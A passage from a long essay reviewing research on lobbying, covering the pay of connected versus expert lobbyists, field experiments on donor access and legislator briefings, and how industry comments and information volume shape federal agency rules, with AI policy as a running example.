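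A report's price also depends on everyone who worked on it, so Bertrand and colleagues tried to isolate each lobbyist's contribution. They followed about 3,900 hired lobbyists who had been active for at least six years and had moved between teams, and estimated how the price changed when each one was listed on a report. Specialists earned no premium in this comparison. By the concentration index, narrower lobbyists earned less, with those who worked on a single issue earning roughly 11 percent less than those who split their work equally between two. Lobbyists with five or more connections earned about 6 to 10 percent more. Having at least one connection made less difference, and that effect largely disappeared once the comparison accounted for lobbyists' political backgrounds. Lobbyists who had worked in the White House earned 12 to 15 percent more.

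Both sets of results can be right. Bertrand and colleagues point out that specialists may earn extra when they work on their own subject but still earn less than generalists on average over all their work.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether clients pay an extra premium for someone who has both access and expertise, as they should if each is worth little without the other. They found no such premium, either for reports or for individual lobbyists. This suggests that clients don't particularly need to find the two in the same person. It doesn't show that access is useful without expertise, because a client with its own engineers can hire a lobbyist for access and supply the knowledge itself.

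Changes in demand also affect the prices of connections and expertise differently. While Republicans held power, lobbyists with Republican ties brought in more revenue than those with Democratic ties, up to 30 percent more in the first year of President George W. Bush's second term. But specialists in a subject did not gain noticeably when it became popular. When spending on an issue rose 10 percent, the number of lobbyists working on it rose about 5 percent, and the share of specialists among them fell.

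Generalists moved into fashionable subjects. A lobbyist can start working on a new subject within weeks, but a close friendship with the new committee chair can take years to build. Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Either lobbyists can easily bring in experts from industry or universities, or they don't need expertise to win. These explanations have very different implications, and we can't tell from prices which is right. Large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology and nuclear energy.

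The Republican premium may partly reflect the period studied. In the early 2000s, the party's leaders ran the K Street Project, which tracked lobbyists' party ties and donations so that access could go to Republicans.

### Former colleagues

Most of this evidence treats a connection as a tie to a politician. But aides do much of the daily work of Congress, and a lobbyist may get further by knowing them. McCrain (2018) tested this idea in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, a version of which appears in the thesis cited above. For each of 2,524 former aides in their first year at a lobbying firm, McCrain counted the former office colleagues who still worked in Congress.

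The average lobbyist had about 70 such former colleagues. Lobbyists with 58 more brought in about $118,000 more in revenue over the year. For former senior aides to House Democrats, the difference was about $215,000. An earlier draft, which McCrain summarised in *Cashing In On Connections*, gave $155,000 for the average lobbyist, so the exact amount depends on choices in the analysis.

McCrain found that lobbyists whose former boss was still a senator also earned more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for how senior the lobbyists' own jobs had been. Ties to staff still mattered. This doesn't overturn the finding about departing senators, because McCrain compared different people, whereas Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied what happened when an aide lost a tie, which couldn't have changed the aide's past job titles. The tie to a senator also remained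 significant in another version of McCrain's analysis, which counted the offices a lobbyist could reach through former colleagues.

A more serious problem is that people who have worked with many colleagues and stayed on good terms with them may be better at their jobs. McCrain tried several ways of accounting for this but concedes that ability can't be observed. *Exit Strategy* found that members of Congress were more productive legislators when they employed aides who later became lobbyists, especially in those aides' final terms. Either lobbying firms hire unusually able people or aides work harder when they are hoping for an offer. In both cases, some of the apparent premium for contacts would be payment for ability.

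Ban and colleagues accounted for skill better by comparing the later lobbying revenue of people who narrowly won election to Congress with that of people who narrowly lost. The two groups should be about equally talented and ambitious, since few votes separated them. The winners generated more revenue, so serving in Congress itself seems to increase lobbying revenue. But service provides contacts, knowledge of the process and knowledge of policy all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them clients wanted.

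Ban and colleagues also found that former aides out-earned their peers when policy was especially uncertain. They connect this to a theory that clients hire former insiders as a kind of insurance, because insiders understand how the process works. But clients might equally want contacts inside government at such times, so this finding also doesn't show whether they are paying for expertise or connections.

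State legislatures offer more variation, because some replace their members much faster than others. Strickland (2020), in *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists*, argues that former legislators lose value as lobbyists when new members replace their old colleagues. *The contingent value of connections* examined the incomes and client lists of former state legislators over seven decades and found that turnover consistently reduced their value as lobbyists, especially where legislators had staff.

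Turnover is useful evidence because it shouldn't affect what a former legislator knows about insurance or water rights. If anything, a chamber full of newcomers should need that knowledge more. Strickland says that former members' knowledge expires along with their connections, but what expires must largely be knowledge of particular people and how they operate.

### Asking the people who hire

A lobbyist's price depends on supply as well as client demand. In *Partisanship, expertise, or connections?*, Miller, McCrain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure demand alone with an experiment on the hiring preferences of organised interests.

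The researchers used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between or rate invented candidates whose traits vary at random. For example, a candidate with policy expertise but few contacts might appear beside a better-connected candidate with less expertise. The researchers decide how often each trait appears, so good contacts can be as common as expertise in the survey even if they are rarer in Washington. They can then estimate how much each trait raises a candidate's chance of being preferred.

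The organisations wanted lobbyists who knew the relevant policy and lobbyists who could get access to decision-makers. Miller and colleagues found little evidence that the organisations valued connections more than expertise, which is quite different from what the price data suggest.

Respondents were choosing invented lobbyists in a survey, so their choices had no real consequences, and some may have given the answer that sounded more professional. The survey found little evidence of a difference between connections and expertise, but this does not show that the two are equally valuable, since a survey can miss a modest gap. Still, if clients mainly wanted connections, an experiment designed to compare the two should have had a good chance of showing it.

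The organisations also preferred lobbyists who shared their politics, but less so when the other side controlled both Congress and the White House. They were apparently willing to give up some political agreement to hire someone the people in power might listen to, which fits the rise and fall of the Republican premium.

### Why a high price doesn't prove influence

Scarcity could explain most of the conflict between the prices and the survey. Suppose ten clients would each pay up to $50,000 for a lobbyist with the right contacts, and the same for one who knows the subject. Four lobbyists have the contacts, thirty know the subject, and all of them would accept as little as $20,000. The clients compete for the four well-connected lobbyists and push their fee up toward $50,000, while the thirty experts compete for ten clients and push their own fee down toward $20,000. Contacts then cost two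 and a half times as much as expertise, although every client values them equally.

Bertrand and colleagues accept this reading of their results and conclude that connections are the scarcer resource. That is a narrower claim than saying connections are more useful to a client or have more effect on a politician.

It is also unclear what a client gets by paying for a connection. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that lobbyists merely carry messages from experts to politicians, because clients wouldn't pay such large fees for that. Trust and knowledge of the politician's constituency are likelier explanations. On the need for trust, Boehner said in 2006 that many lobbyists were strangers to members of Congress and that some would mislead them. Without long-standing relationships, he said, "there is no way for us to tell the difference".

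If Boehner was right, part of the extra pay that connected lobbyists earn is for being believed. Hirsch and colleagues' gatekeeping theory would explain it the same way. Knowing that a bill would close a factory in a politician's district is even closer to expertise, but a study that measures connections by donations or past jobs would count the value of that knowledge as the value of a connection.

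Public filings also omit some of the people clients are paying for. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studied former members of Congress and senior aides who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when these people arrived, while unregistered employees with no background in Congress had no comparable effect. After Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a policy adviser, its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, though one case can't show that he caused the increase. Any study that looks only at registered lobbyists will wrongly attribute revenue brought in by unregistered employees to the lobbyists who signed the reports.

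One could know exactly what clients pay for connections and still know little about how much connections change policy. A company with $1 billion at stake would break even on a $1 million fee that improved its chances by only a tenth of a percentage point. Clients may also misjudge what they are buying, and lobbying firms have a strong incentive to exaggerate the value of their contacts. Egerod and McCrain say that the higher earnings of connected lobbyists are not in themselves evidence of influence over policy.

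Former legislators "actually deliver results for their clients more often than non-revolvers", according to a passage from Strickland's work quoted in the Public Affairs Council's *Secrets of the 'Revolving Door'* (2020). But former legislators are expensive, and the clients who can afford them may also have more allies and more money for everything else. Lobbyists can also choose their clients, and a former committee chair would probably avoid causes that are likely to fail. Ruling out these other explanations would require choosing at random which lawmakers hear from a lobbyist, and a few researchers have done this.

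## Does a meeting or a piece of evidence change what lawmakers do?

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the U.S. House, all from the same party, to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The supporters had all given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) compares how those offices and the others responded. Because the choice was random, old friendships and shared politics are unlikely to explain a large difference between the two groups.

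### Who turns up to meet a donor

The two versions of the email were nearly identical. One offered a meeting with "active political donors" and the other with "concerned constituents". Both asked to meet the representative or, failing that, an aide such as the chief of staff.

| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
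| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| More junior staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody (no meeting) | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office agreed to meet, but a large difference to who came. The representative or a senior aide attended in 12 of the 64 offices where the request mentioned donations, and in only 7 of the other 127. If mentioning donations had no effect, a gap that large would appear about once in 200 tries. The evidence about representatives alone is weaker, since only eight of them attended. TIME described the attendance percentages as shares of the 86 meetings that took place, but they are shares of all the offices CREDO asked.

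The emails did not identify the supporters as past donors to the representative being contacted. An office may have been hoping to win a first donation, or to prevent one to an opponent. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that some offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill.

Better access didn't visibly win the bill more support. Nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in the same proportion in both groups. Several of them came from offices that had never answered the emails. Nine cosponsors are too few to rule out a useful effect, and the bill never came to a vote.

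*More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) described an invented request to 436 congressional staffers, varying who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more likely to say they would meet a donor or lobbyist than a constituent. Their answers may not match their behaviour, because they didn't have to schedule a real meeting and may not have wanted to admit to favouring donors. The result also conflicts with CREDO's less than it appears to, because CREDO's donors got meetings with more important people but not many more meetings.

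### What aides say about contributors

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional aides in August 2016, and 101 responded, a response rate of 9.6 percent. They report that about 45 percent of aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution, though the evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests.

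Few aides would admit this if asked directly, so the researchers used a list experiment. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative and a staffer from the other party. They said how many of them had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one. The extra item should account for the difference of about 0.45, which implies that roughly 45 percent of aides would have picked it.

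The estimate is very imprecise because only about 50 aides saw each list. Its standard error is 0.27, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly 100 percent.

An aide who counted the item was reporting a new perspective after speaking with a group that had contributed. The aide wasn't saying that the money was the reason, or that they had switched sides. The group may simply have had a good argument, and the result would then be evidence that expertise can influence aides once a group has access to them.

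In another experiment in the same survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters very or somewhat representative of their constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. This messenger effect is strange, since a company's employees are hardly a cross-section of a district. Its influence may be limited, though, because aides weren't significantly more likely to say they would mention the employees' letters to their boss than letters from ordinary constituents. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version of the letters, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

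### Briefing legislators at random

The effect of evidence on lawmakers is easier to test in state legislatures. Zelizer worked for the Veterans Caucus of a Southern legislature. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer described personally briefing about 75 legislators, with material prepared on 16 bills. Each legislator heard about a random selection of the bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) could therefore compare support for the bills covered in briefings with support for the rest.

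Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had received a briefing on it. The increase was about 5 percentage points, or roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings.

On one bill, legislators seem to have responded to what the research said, rather than just being polite to the caucus that visited them. The bill had a drafting flaw, and the briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard the briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, but experimental evidence that information changed actual votes is rare.

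In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) found that the briefings had the most influence on bills that a legislator was already ideologically inclined to support. They did little to convince likely opponents, so they left the two sides further apart. This partly fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mainly help their allies. The briefings did change legislators' behavior, but largely by making probable supporters sure enough to sign.

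The comparison may also understate the effect. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) argues from two field experiments that legislators take cues from one another. If a legislator without a briefing copies a colleague who had one, the briefing has influenced both, but in a simple comparison their matching positions look like evidence that briefings don't matter.

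### The same facts from a different person

A year after those briefings, an experiment in the same legislature tested whether it matters who presents the research. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) randomly assigned 81 legislators to meet the caucus staffer, a citizen advocate, or neither. The staffer and the advocate presented the same research on four bills, chosen at random from 16 for each legislator.

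The advocate was well placed to succeed. He was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, went to caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills assigned to the staffer's briefings, 13.5 percent of those assigned to the advocate's and 16.3 percent of the rest. On those figures, the staffer's briefings raised support by about 10 points and the advocate's did not raise it.

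But by chance, the staffer's briefings had covered two bills that were popular anyway unusually often. When Camp and colleagues accounted for which bills each person covered, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The advocate's effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and on a rough calculation, the difference between them isn't either.

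Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have a credibility advantage over outside advocates. The earlier briefings make that plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, partly because it had only one staffer and one advocate. The difference could come from the two individuals rather than their jobs. The staffer, apparently Zelizer, also gave the earlier briefings and may just be good at briefing legislators.

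Even without the comparison, the advocate's result makes an effect as large as the one from the earlier staff briefings look unlikely. He had access, existing relationships and the relevant research, and the top of the 95 percent range for his effect is about 3 points.

### Emails, phone calls and dinners

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state, where legislators are well paid and sit all year. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's in-house lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. Each legislator also got a one-page research report on one of the items, chosen at random. It explained, for example, that a grant programme had funded only half of the previous year's applications.

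Legislators were no more likely to tweet support for an item when they received a report on it. In 2016, 1.4 percent tweeted support for the item covered in their report, compared with 2.9 percent for the other item. In 2017, the figures were 2.4 and 3.4 percent. In 2018, the president of a college trade association emailed 96 of 196 legislators about student aid, and none of the 196 tweeted about it.

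In 2016 and 2017 every legislator received the request to tweet, so the experiments separated the effect of the research from the effect of being contacted. They weren't a demanding test of research, though, because some legislators probably never opened what they were sent. Others wrote back, including one who said "I am on board". Support may also take forms more useful to a college than a tweet.

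Phone calls may not do much better. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's staffer did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect from lobbying outside a formal office. A lobbying firm in a U.S. state randomly chose which legislators to lobby this way. According to *Audience*, Climate Advocacy Lab's list of research summaries for campaigners, those legislators were more likely to take the client's side in public than legislators whom the firm lobbied in their offices or didn't contact. Camp and colleagues put the increase at 12 percentage points. They describe the social lobbying as taking a legislator's aide to dinner, and say that lobbying the aide in the capitol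 building did not work.

An aide at dinner may listen for longer, come away liking the lobbyist, or feel obliged to return the favour. If the extra time explains the result, the lobbyist's arguments got a better hearing, but if liking or obligation explains it, the arguments may hardly have mattered. The experiment, which Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues report in *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, can't distinguish between these explanations. Lopez is also a lobbyist, identified in the paper as a partner at K Street Consulting. Working with lobbyists made a realistic experiment possible, but lobbyists also gain from a finding that their dinners work.

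### Evidence from experts

Officials may respond differently when the evidence comes from experts who are not working for a client. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence, whether the findings were more welcome to Democrats or to Republicans.

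That is more encouraging than research on how partisan voters handle unwelcome facts might suggest. But the officials were answering a survey, with no colleague, donor or opposing expert present to dispute the findings. The findings were also well established, so officials didn't have to decide whether the experts were right.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured what officials did as well as what they believed, in experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

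This is the best evidence here that research can change policy itself, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, they raise money for the mayor's own government, and few people will organise against them. A member of Congress convinced by a study still needs a majority to change policy.

Congressional aides also seem to care a good deal about who provides the evidence. In the experiment by Furnas and colleagues, aides were more likely to use information, and to recommend the position it supported, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. They also thought this information was representative of their constituents' opinions.

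Furnas (2020), in *Outsourced Congress*, found a similar pattern when aides rated the sources they rely on. Aides generally put the most trust in Congress's own nonpartisan bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service. Moderate aides trusted think tanks on both sides much less than these bodies. The most ideological aides trusted friendly think tanks nearly as much as the nonpartisan bodies and had almost no trust in hostile ones. Aides' own ideology predicted these ratings far better than that of the members they worked for. This evidence is correlational, but it weakens the case for Krishna and Morgan's remedy of consulting experts with opposing biases, since the most ideological aides, who most need an opposing expert, are the least inclined to believe one.

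Members of the public may be less sensitive to who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by an AI model. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

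Those readers were not lawmakers, had no working relationship with the author, and would face no voters or colleagues afterwards. "AI" and "human expert" also describe only a kind of author, while a lobbyist has a known client and perhaps a record of misleading people. We can't infer from the result whether a senator's aide would treat the same memo differently if it came from a large developer rather than a safety group.

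### What each experiment can speak to

The experiments differ in what they measured, and only some changed the messenger while keeping the message the same.

| Experiment | What varied | Same message, different messenger? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Calling attendees donors or constituents | Yes | Attendance |
| Furnas and colleagues | Petitioner, request and evidence in an invented case | Yes, along with other changes | What aides said they would do |
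| Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, list | Whether the list included a contributing group | No | Recalled changes in perspective |
| Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, letters | Who wrote the imagined letters | Yes | Beliefs about constituents and planned advice |
| Zelizer | Which bills the briefing covered | No | Cosponsorship and votes |
| Camp and colleagues, Southern state | Briefing by a staffer, an advocate or nobody | Yes | Cosponsorship |
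| Camp and colleagues, Northern state | Research report or email | No | Tweets |
| Grose and colleagues | Place of the meeting | No | Public support |
| Lee | Expert findings | No | Beliefs and preferences |
| Hjort and colleagues | Research findings | No | Beliefs and adoption of a policy |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Author label | Yes | Opinions of the public |

Only the Southern experiment by Camp and colleagues had different people give real lawmakers the same research and then tracked what the lawmakers did. Its results are too imprecise to settle much. The CREDO experiment provides clearer evidence about who gets access, but hardly any about influence.

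None of these experiments properly tests whether access and expertise depend on each other. That would take four groups of offices: one that gets a meeting with a senior aide and a good memo, one that gets only the meeting, one that gets only the memo, and one that gets neither. If the memo worked equally well with and without the meeting, an advocacy group with good research would not need contacts.

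The experiment also left out some of the legislators who matter most. In the Northern state, Camp and colleagues excluded a handful of party leaders because the college's lobbyist had to contact them regardless. In 2018, they also excluded important committee leaders. A lobbyist who fails to persuade 200 ordinary legislators to tweet might still achieve a lot by persuading one committee chair.

Camp and colleagues also ran their experiments after the text of the bills was largely settled. A count of cosponsors would not show whether lobbyists had helped write a bill or had got a clause taken out before anyone saw it.

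### Technical subjects

Hardly any of this research with officials involves claims that they would struggle to check, apart from Schiff and Schiff's experiment with emails about AI policy. A legislator who doubts a briefing on a tax break for disabled veterans can ask the legislature's staff what it would cost. A mayor can send reminder letters and see whether people pay. CREDO's bill to ban a chemical was probably the most technical subject, but CREDO varied only how it described its supporters, not the evidence about the chemical.

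The effects could be larger or smaller on technical subjects. Zelizer takes the effect of the briefings as a sign that some legislators avoid taking positions because they lack information. More legislators should be in that position on an unfamiliar subject like AI, so a good briefing might move more of them. But legislators who can't judge the briefing themselves have to rely more on their opinion of whoever gives it. The veterans' advocate apparently failed to persuade legislators even with fairly simple facts and good relationships. A stranger with a forecast about AI might do worse than the advocate, while a trusted staffer with the same forecast might do much better than Zelizer did.

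Researchers could test whether congressional aides rely on the sender's name instead of checking a memo's claims. They could send offices the same memo on AI testing from a developer, a safety group or a nonpartisan research office, and offer a random half of the offices an independent engineer to check it. If aides do rely on the name, the sender should matter less in the offices offered an engineer.

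## What changes when the subject is highly technical?

When a bill depends on a technical question, lawmakers need more help and are worse at telling good help from bad. The need for help should make expertise more valuable, since the counsel working on the incident-reporting bill can't write a sensible definition of "safety incident" without someone who understands AI testing. But the counsel also can't check what that person says and has to judge it by the person's record, as with the careful and alarmist sources earlier. That should make trusted contacts more valuable too.

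Both effects could occur at once. The counsel may want an engineer's help more than ever and still accept it only from an engineer whom a friend recommends. When officials have technical staff, good data should matter more and contacts less. A toxicologist at a federal agency, for example, needs a manufacturer's data but can also find mistakes in it. Comparing Congress with the agencies is therefore a rough test, though the two differ in many other ways.

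### What technical help Congress has

Congress used to have its own staff for technical questions. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise committees on new technologies, and stopped funding it in 1995, when the office had 143 employees and an annual budget of about $22 million. The new Republican majority in the House also cut committee staff by about a third that year.

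No single body has replaced the office. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team that assesses new technologies and advises committees. But a full technology assessment can take a year or more, and a counsel may need to know by the afternoon whether an amendment makes sense.

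A House member's own office can employ only 18 permanent staff, whose work includes answering phones and helping constituents with their problems, so the aide who handles AI probably handles several other subjects too. Many aides leave within a few years.

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) write in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* that committees now deal with more issues, in less time and with less in-house expertise, and they would expect committees to compensate by relying more on outside research. The share of documents from congressional committees and ideological think tanks that cited at least one scientific paper rose from less than 20 percent in 1995 to more than 35 percent in 2020. This only loosely fits the prediction that lawmakers value expertise more when they have less of their own, because the rise was especially steep among the think tanks, and the committee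 documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so many of the citations may come from people whom a committee invited to speak.

### Lobbying firms with few engineers

If technical subjects raised the demand for expert lobbyists, we would expect lobbying firms to hire scientists and engineers. The large firms studied by Bertrand and colleagues employed few, judging by the biographies the firms posted online. Those biographies might omit a technical degree, and some lobbyists don't work for lobbying firms. Still, the firms evidently didn't think technical training would attract clients.

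The technical expertise probably comes from the client's own engineers, while the lobbying firm gets them a meeting and tells them which of their points a senator will care about. Trade associations, consultants and university researchers can also supply expertise. A client's spending on its engineers mostly falls outside the fee it pays a lobbying firm, so the fee can understate what the client spends on expertise. A small advocacy group with no engineers has to find both the contacts and the technical knowledge.

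Material from lobbyists' clients can reach Congress almost unaltered. Bertrand and colleagues quote a 2009 news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech had ghostwritten all or part of the statements that more than a dozen lawmakers put into the record of the House debate on health care. The episode fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as free labour for lawmakers, but it doesn't show that Genentech changed anyone's vote.

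### Comments that anyone can read

The effect of expertise is easier to study in federal agencies than in Congress, because much of the argument is in writing. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important objections. Researchers can compare the proposal, the comments and the final rule, but they rarely have a record of a lobbyist's conversation with a senator.

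Anyone can submit a comment on a proposed rule, but a good one can be expensive. Companies and interest groups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professionally written comments, according to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023). Libgober and Rashin also cite an estimate that about half of reported lobbying spending goes toward influencing how agencies carry out laws.

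Early studies found little sign that business had more influence than other commenters, but later work with more data reached a different conclusion. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports that Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Other research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments.

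Businesses might influence regulation because they supply better information or because agencies fear lawsuits and businesses' allies in Congress. Libgober and Rashin examined comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve Congress or the courts. This supports the first explanation, though a large bank has little need to threaten a lawsuit when regulators already know it can sue.

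Regulators say they want information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But the officials were describing their own work, and few people would tell a researcher that they preferred comments from important companies.

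Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, compares information with political power more directly. Members of Congress also comment on proposed rules, and a committee chair who oversees an agency can make trouble for it in ways that an ordinary member can't. Kinnard counted how often the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, cited members' comments in its final rules from 2010 to 2022. Committee chairs and members of the majority party were cited no more often than others. Longer comments got more citations, but this may not mean that substance mattered more than standing, because a longer letter makes more points and so gives the agency more to cite, even if the agency treats every point the same way.

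### Citations without changes

An agency's citation of a comment may also be very weak evidence of influence. Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation, as Tran and colleagues describe it, is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. An agency that often cites a company in a final rule may therefore do so more because it fears a lawsuit than because the company influenced it.

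Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found something similar in prominent rules. Requests to clarify the wording led to changes more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response.

Commenters who support a proposal can win without getting it changed. In 2021, the SEC proposed that companies disclose more about why they buy back their own shares. Kinnard describes a letter of support from Senators Marco Rubio, a Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, which the SEC cited in the final rule in 2023. The agency kept its disclosure requirements largely as they were and rejected requests to weaken them from business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber sued, and a federal appeals court threw the rule out that December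 because the SEC had failed to respond properly to comments and to analyse the rule's costs and benefits.

Fan and Yao split EPA rules into separate requirements, such as a pollution limit or a reporting deadline, and used an AI model to match comments to the requirements they discussed. Across 12,243 requirements in 29 rulemakings, the EPA revised 69.0 percent of those that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made no clear difference. Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed.

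Fan and Yao could easily have missed the comments that mattered most, so that last result may not mean that comments hardly matter. More than half of the comments in their full EPA collection consisted only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit long technical arguments, but only 1,634 of the 70,075 comments they analysed came from attachments. Some requirements that appear to have drawn no comment may have drawn a detailed objection in a file outside the sample.

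Fan and Yao argue that the main inequality arises before the agency responds, because only some people can find and contest a requirement. A 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of requirements, and a reader may need an engineer to notice which one will cause trouble. Their data on commenters are too rough to establish this, since they had to infer from each comment's title whether it came from an organisation. But their argument plausibly explains how expertise can matter even if agencies treat every comment fairly.

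### Meetings and early drafts

Written comments are only part of the contact between agencies and industry. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski point out that agencies make many of their most important decisions before they publish a proposal. Agencies are also most open to alternatives at that stage, and most in need of outside information. But an outsider may not know that an agency is drafting anything, so the people best placed to supply expertise are those who already have access.

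Research that Kinnard reviews suggests meetings can be very valuable even at agencies with many experts. Firms that commented and met with the Federal Reserve, which employs hundreds of economists, saw unusual rises in their share prices when it released its rules. The gains totaled tens of billions of dollars and were associated mainly with the meetings, not the comments. Another study found that groups that met with the White House budget office, which reviews new rules, were able to get rules changed, and that business groups had more success than public interest groups.

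These results suggest that access still matters when officials can check technical claims. They don't show that access worked without expertise, because a bank can use a meeting to explain how a rule would affect its balance sheet. The banks with the most to gain from a rule are also presumably the most likely to ask for a meeting, so the meetings may not have caused all of the rise in share prices.

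### Information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Bribery and the promise of a job are its familiar forms. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a less obvious form called information capture, in which a group gains control over a regulatory decision through the volume or technical complexity of the information it supplies. Even if the information is all true, the agency has to work through it, and groups with fewer experts may be unable to answer it or even follow the discussion.

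*Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of how industry handled data on a toxic chemical, reports that manufacturers generate much of the data, often unpublished, that the EPA uses to assess the risks of widely used chemicals. Manufacturers also work closely with the agency to evaluate the data. In 2002, Paul Gilman, the EPA administrator's science adviser, complained that working with outside parties on toxicological reviews took staff "as much or more time" as doing the reviews in-house. Two years later, the EPA announced that it would give industry more say in the science behind its pesticide reviews to make them faster. Gilman's complaint is good evidence that outside information can be a burden, but it doesn't show that the burden changed any particular decision.

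A model by Groll and O'Halloran shows how it could. An agency wants a rule of a certain strictness and the industry wants no rule. Once the agency makes a proposal, the industry can weaken it by submitting analyses, testifying, lobbying more widely or threatening to sue. Let α measure how much this effort costs the industry and β how much of a burden it is to the agency. The agency anticipates all of this when it writes the proposal. If Congress has left it enough discretion, the result is

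final strictness = the strictness the agency wants − β/(2α).

Suppose the agency wants a strictness of 0.6, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The final rule then has a strictness of 0.4. If producing analyses becomes half as costly for the industry, α falls to 0.25 and the final strictness falls to 0.2. If the burden on the agency (β) triples instead, the final strictness falls to zero. In that case the agency proposes a rule the industry already likes and the industry doesn't need to lobby, so a researcher who searched the comments on the rule for signs of influence would find none.

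In the model, lobbying can only weaken a rule. Because the model doesn't distinguish an overwhelming volume of documents from a short memo that corrects a real mistake, it is little help in judging how much of industry's influence is harmful. It also isn't clear that businesses overwhelm policymakers with information when they comment on AI policy, since Tran and colleagues found that they cited less evidence than most other organisations did.

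Groll and O'Halloran also discuss research on partial capture, in which an agency moves closer to an industry's views so that the industry will tell it more. The logic is the same as in cheap talk. An agency could hire a director the industry likes, get much better information as a result, and use it to write a weaker rule. The public would gain a better-informed agency but lose some of the independence with which the agency was supposed to use that information.

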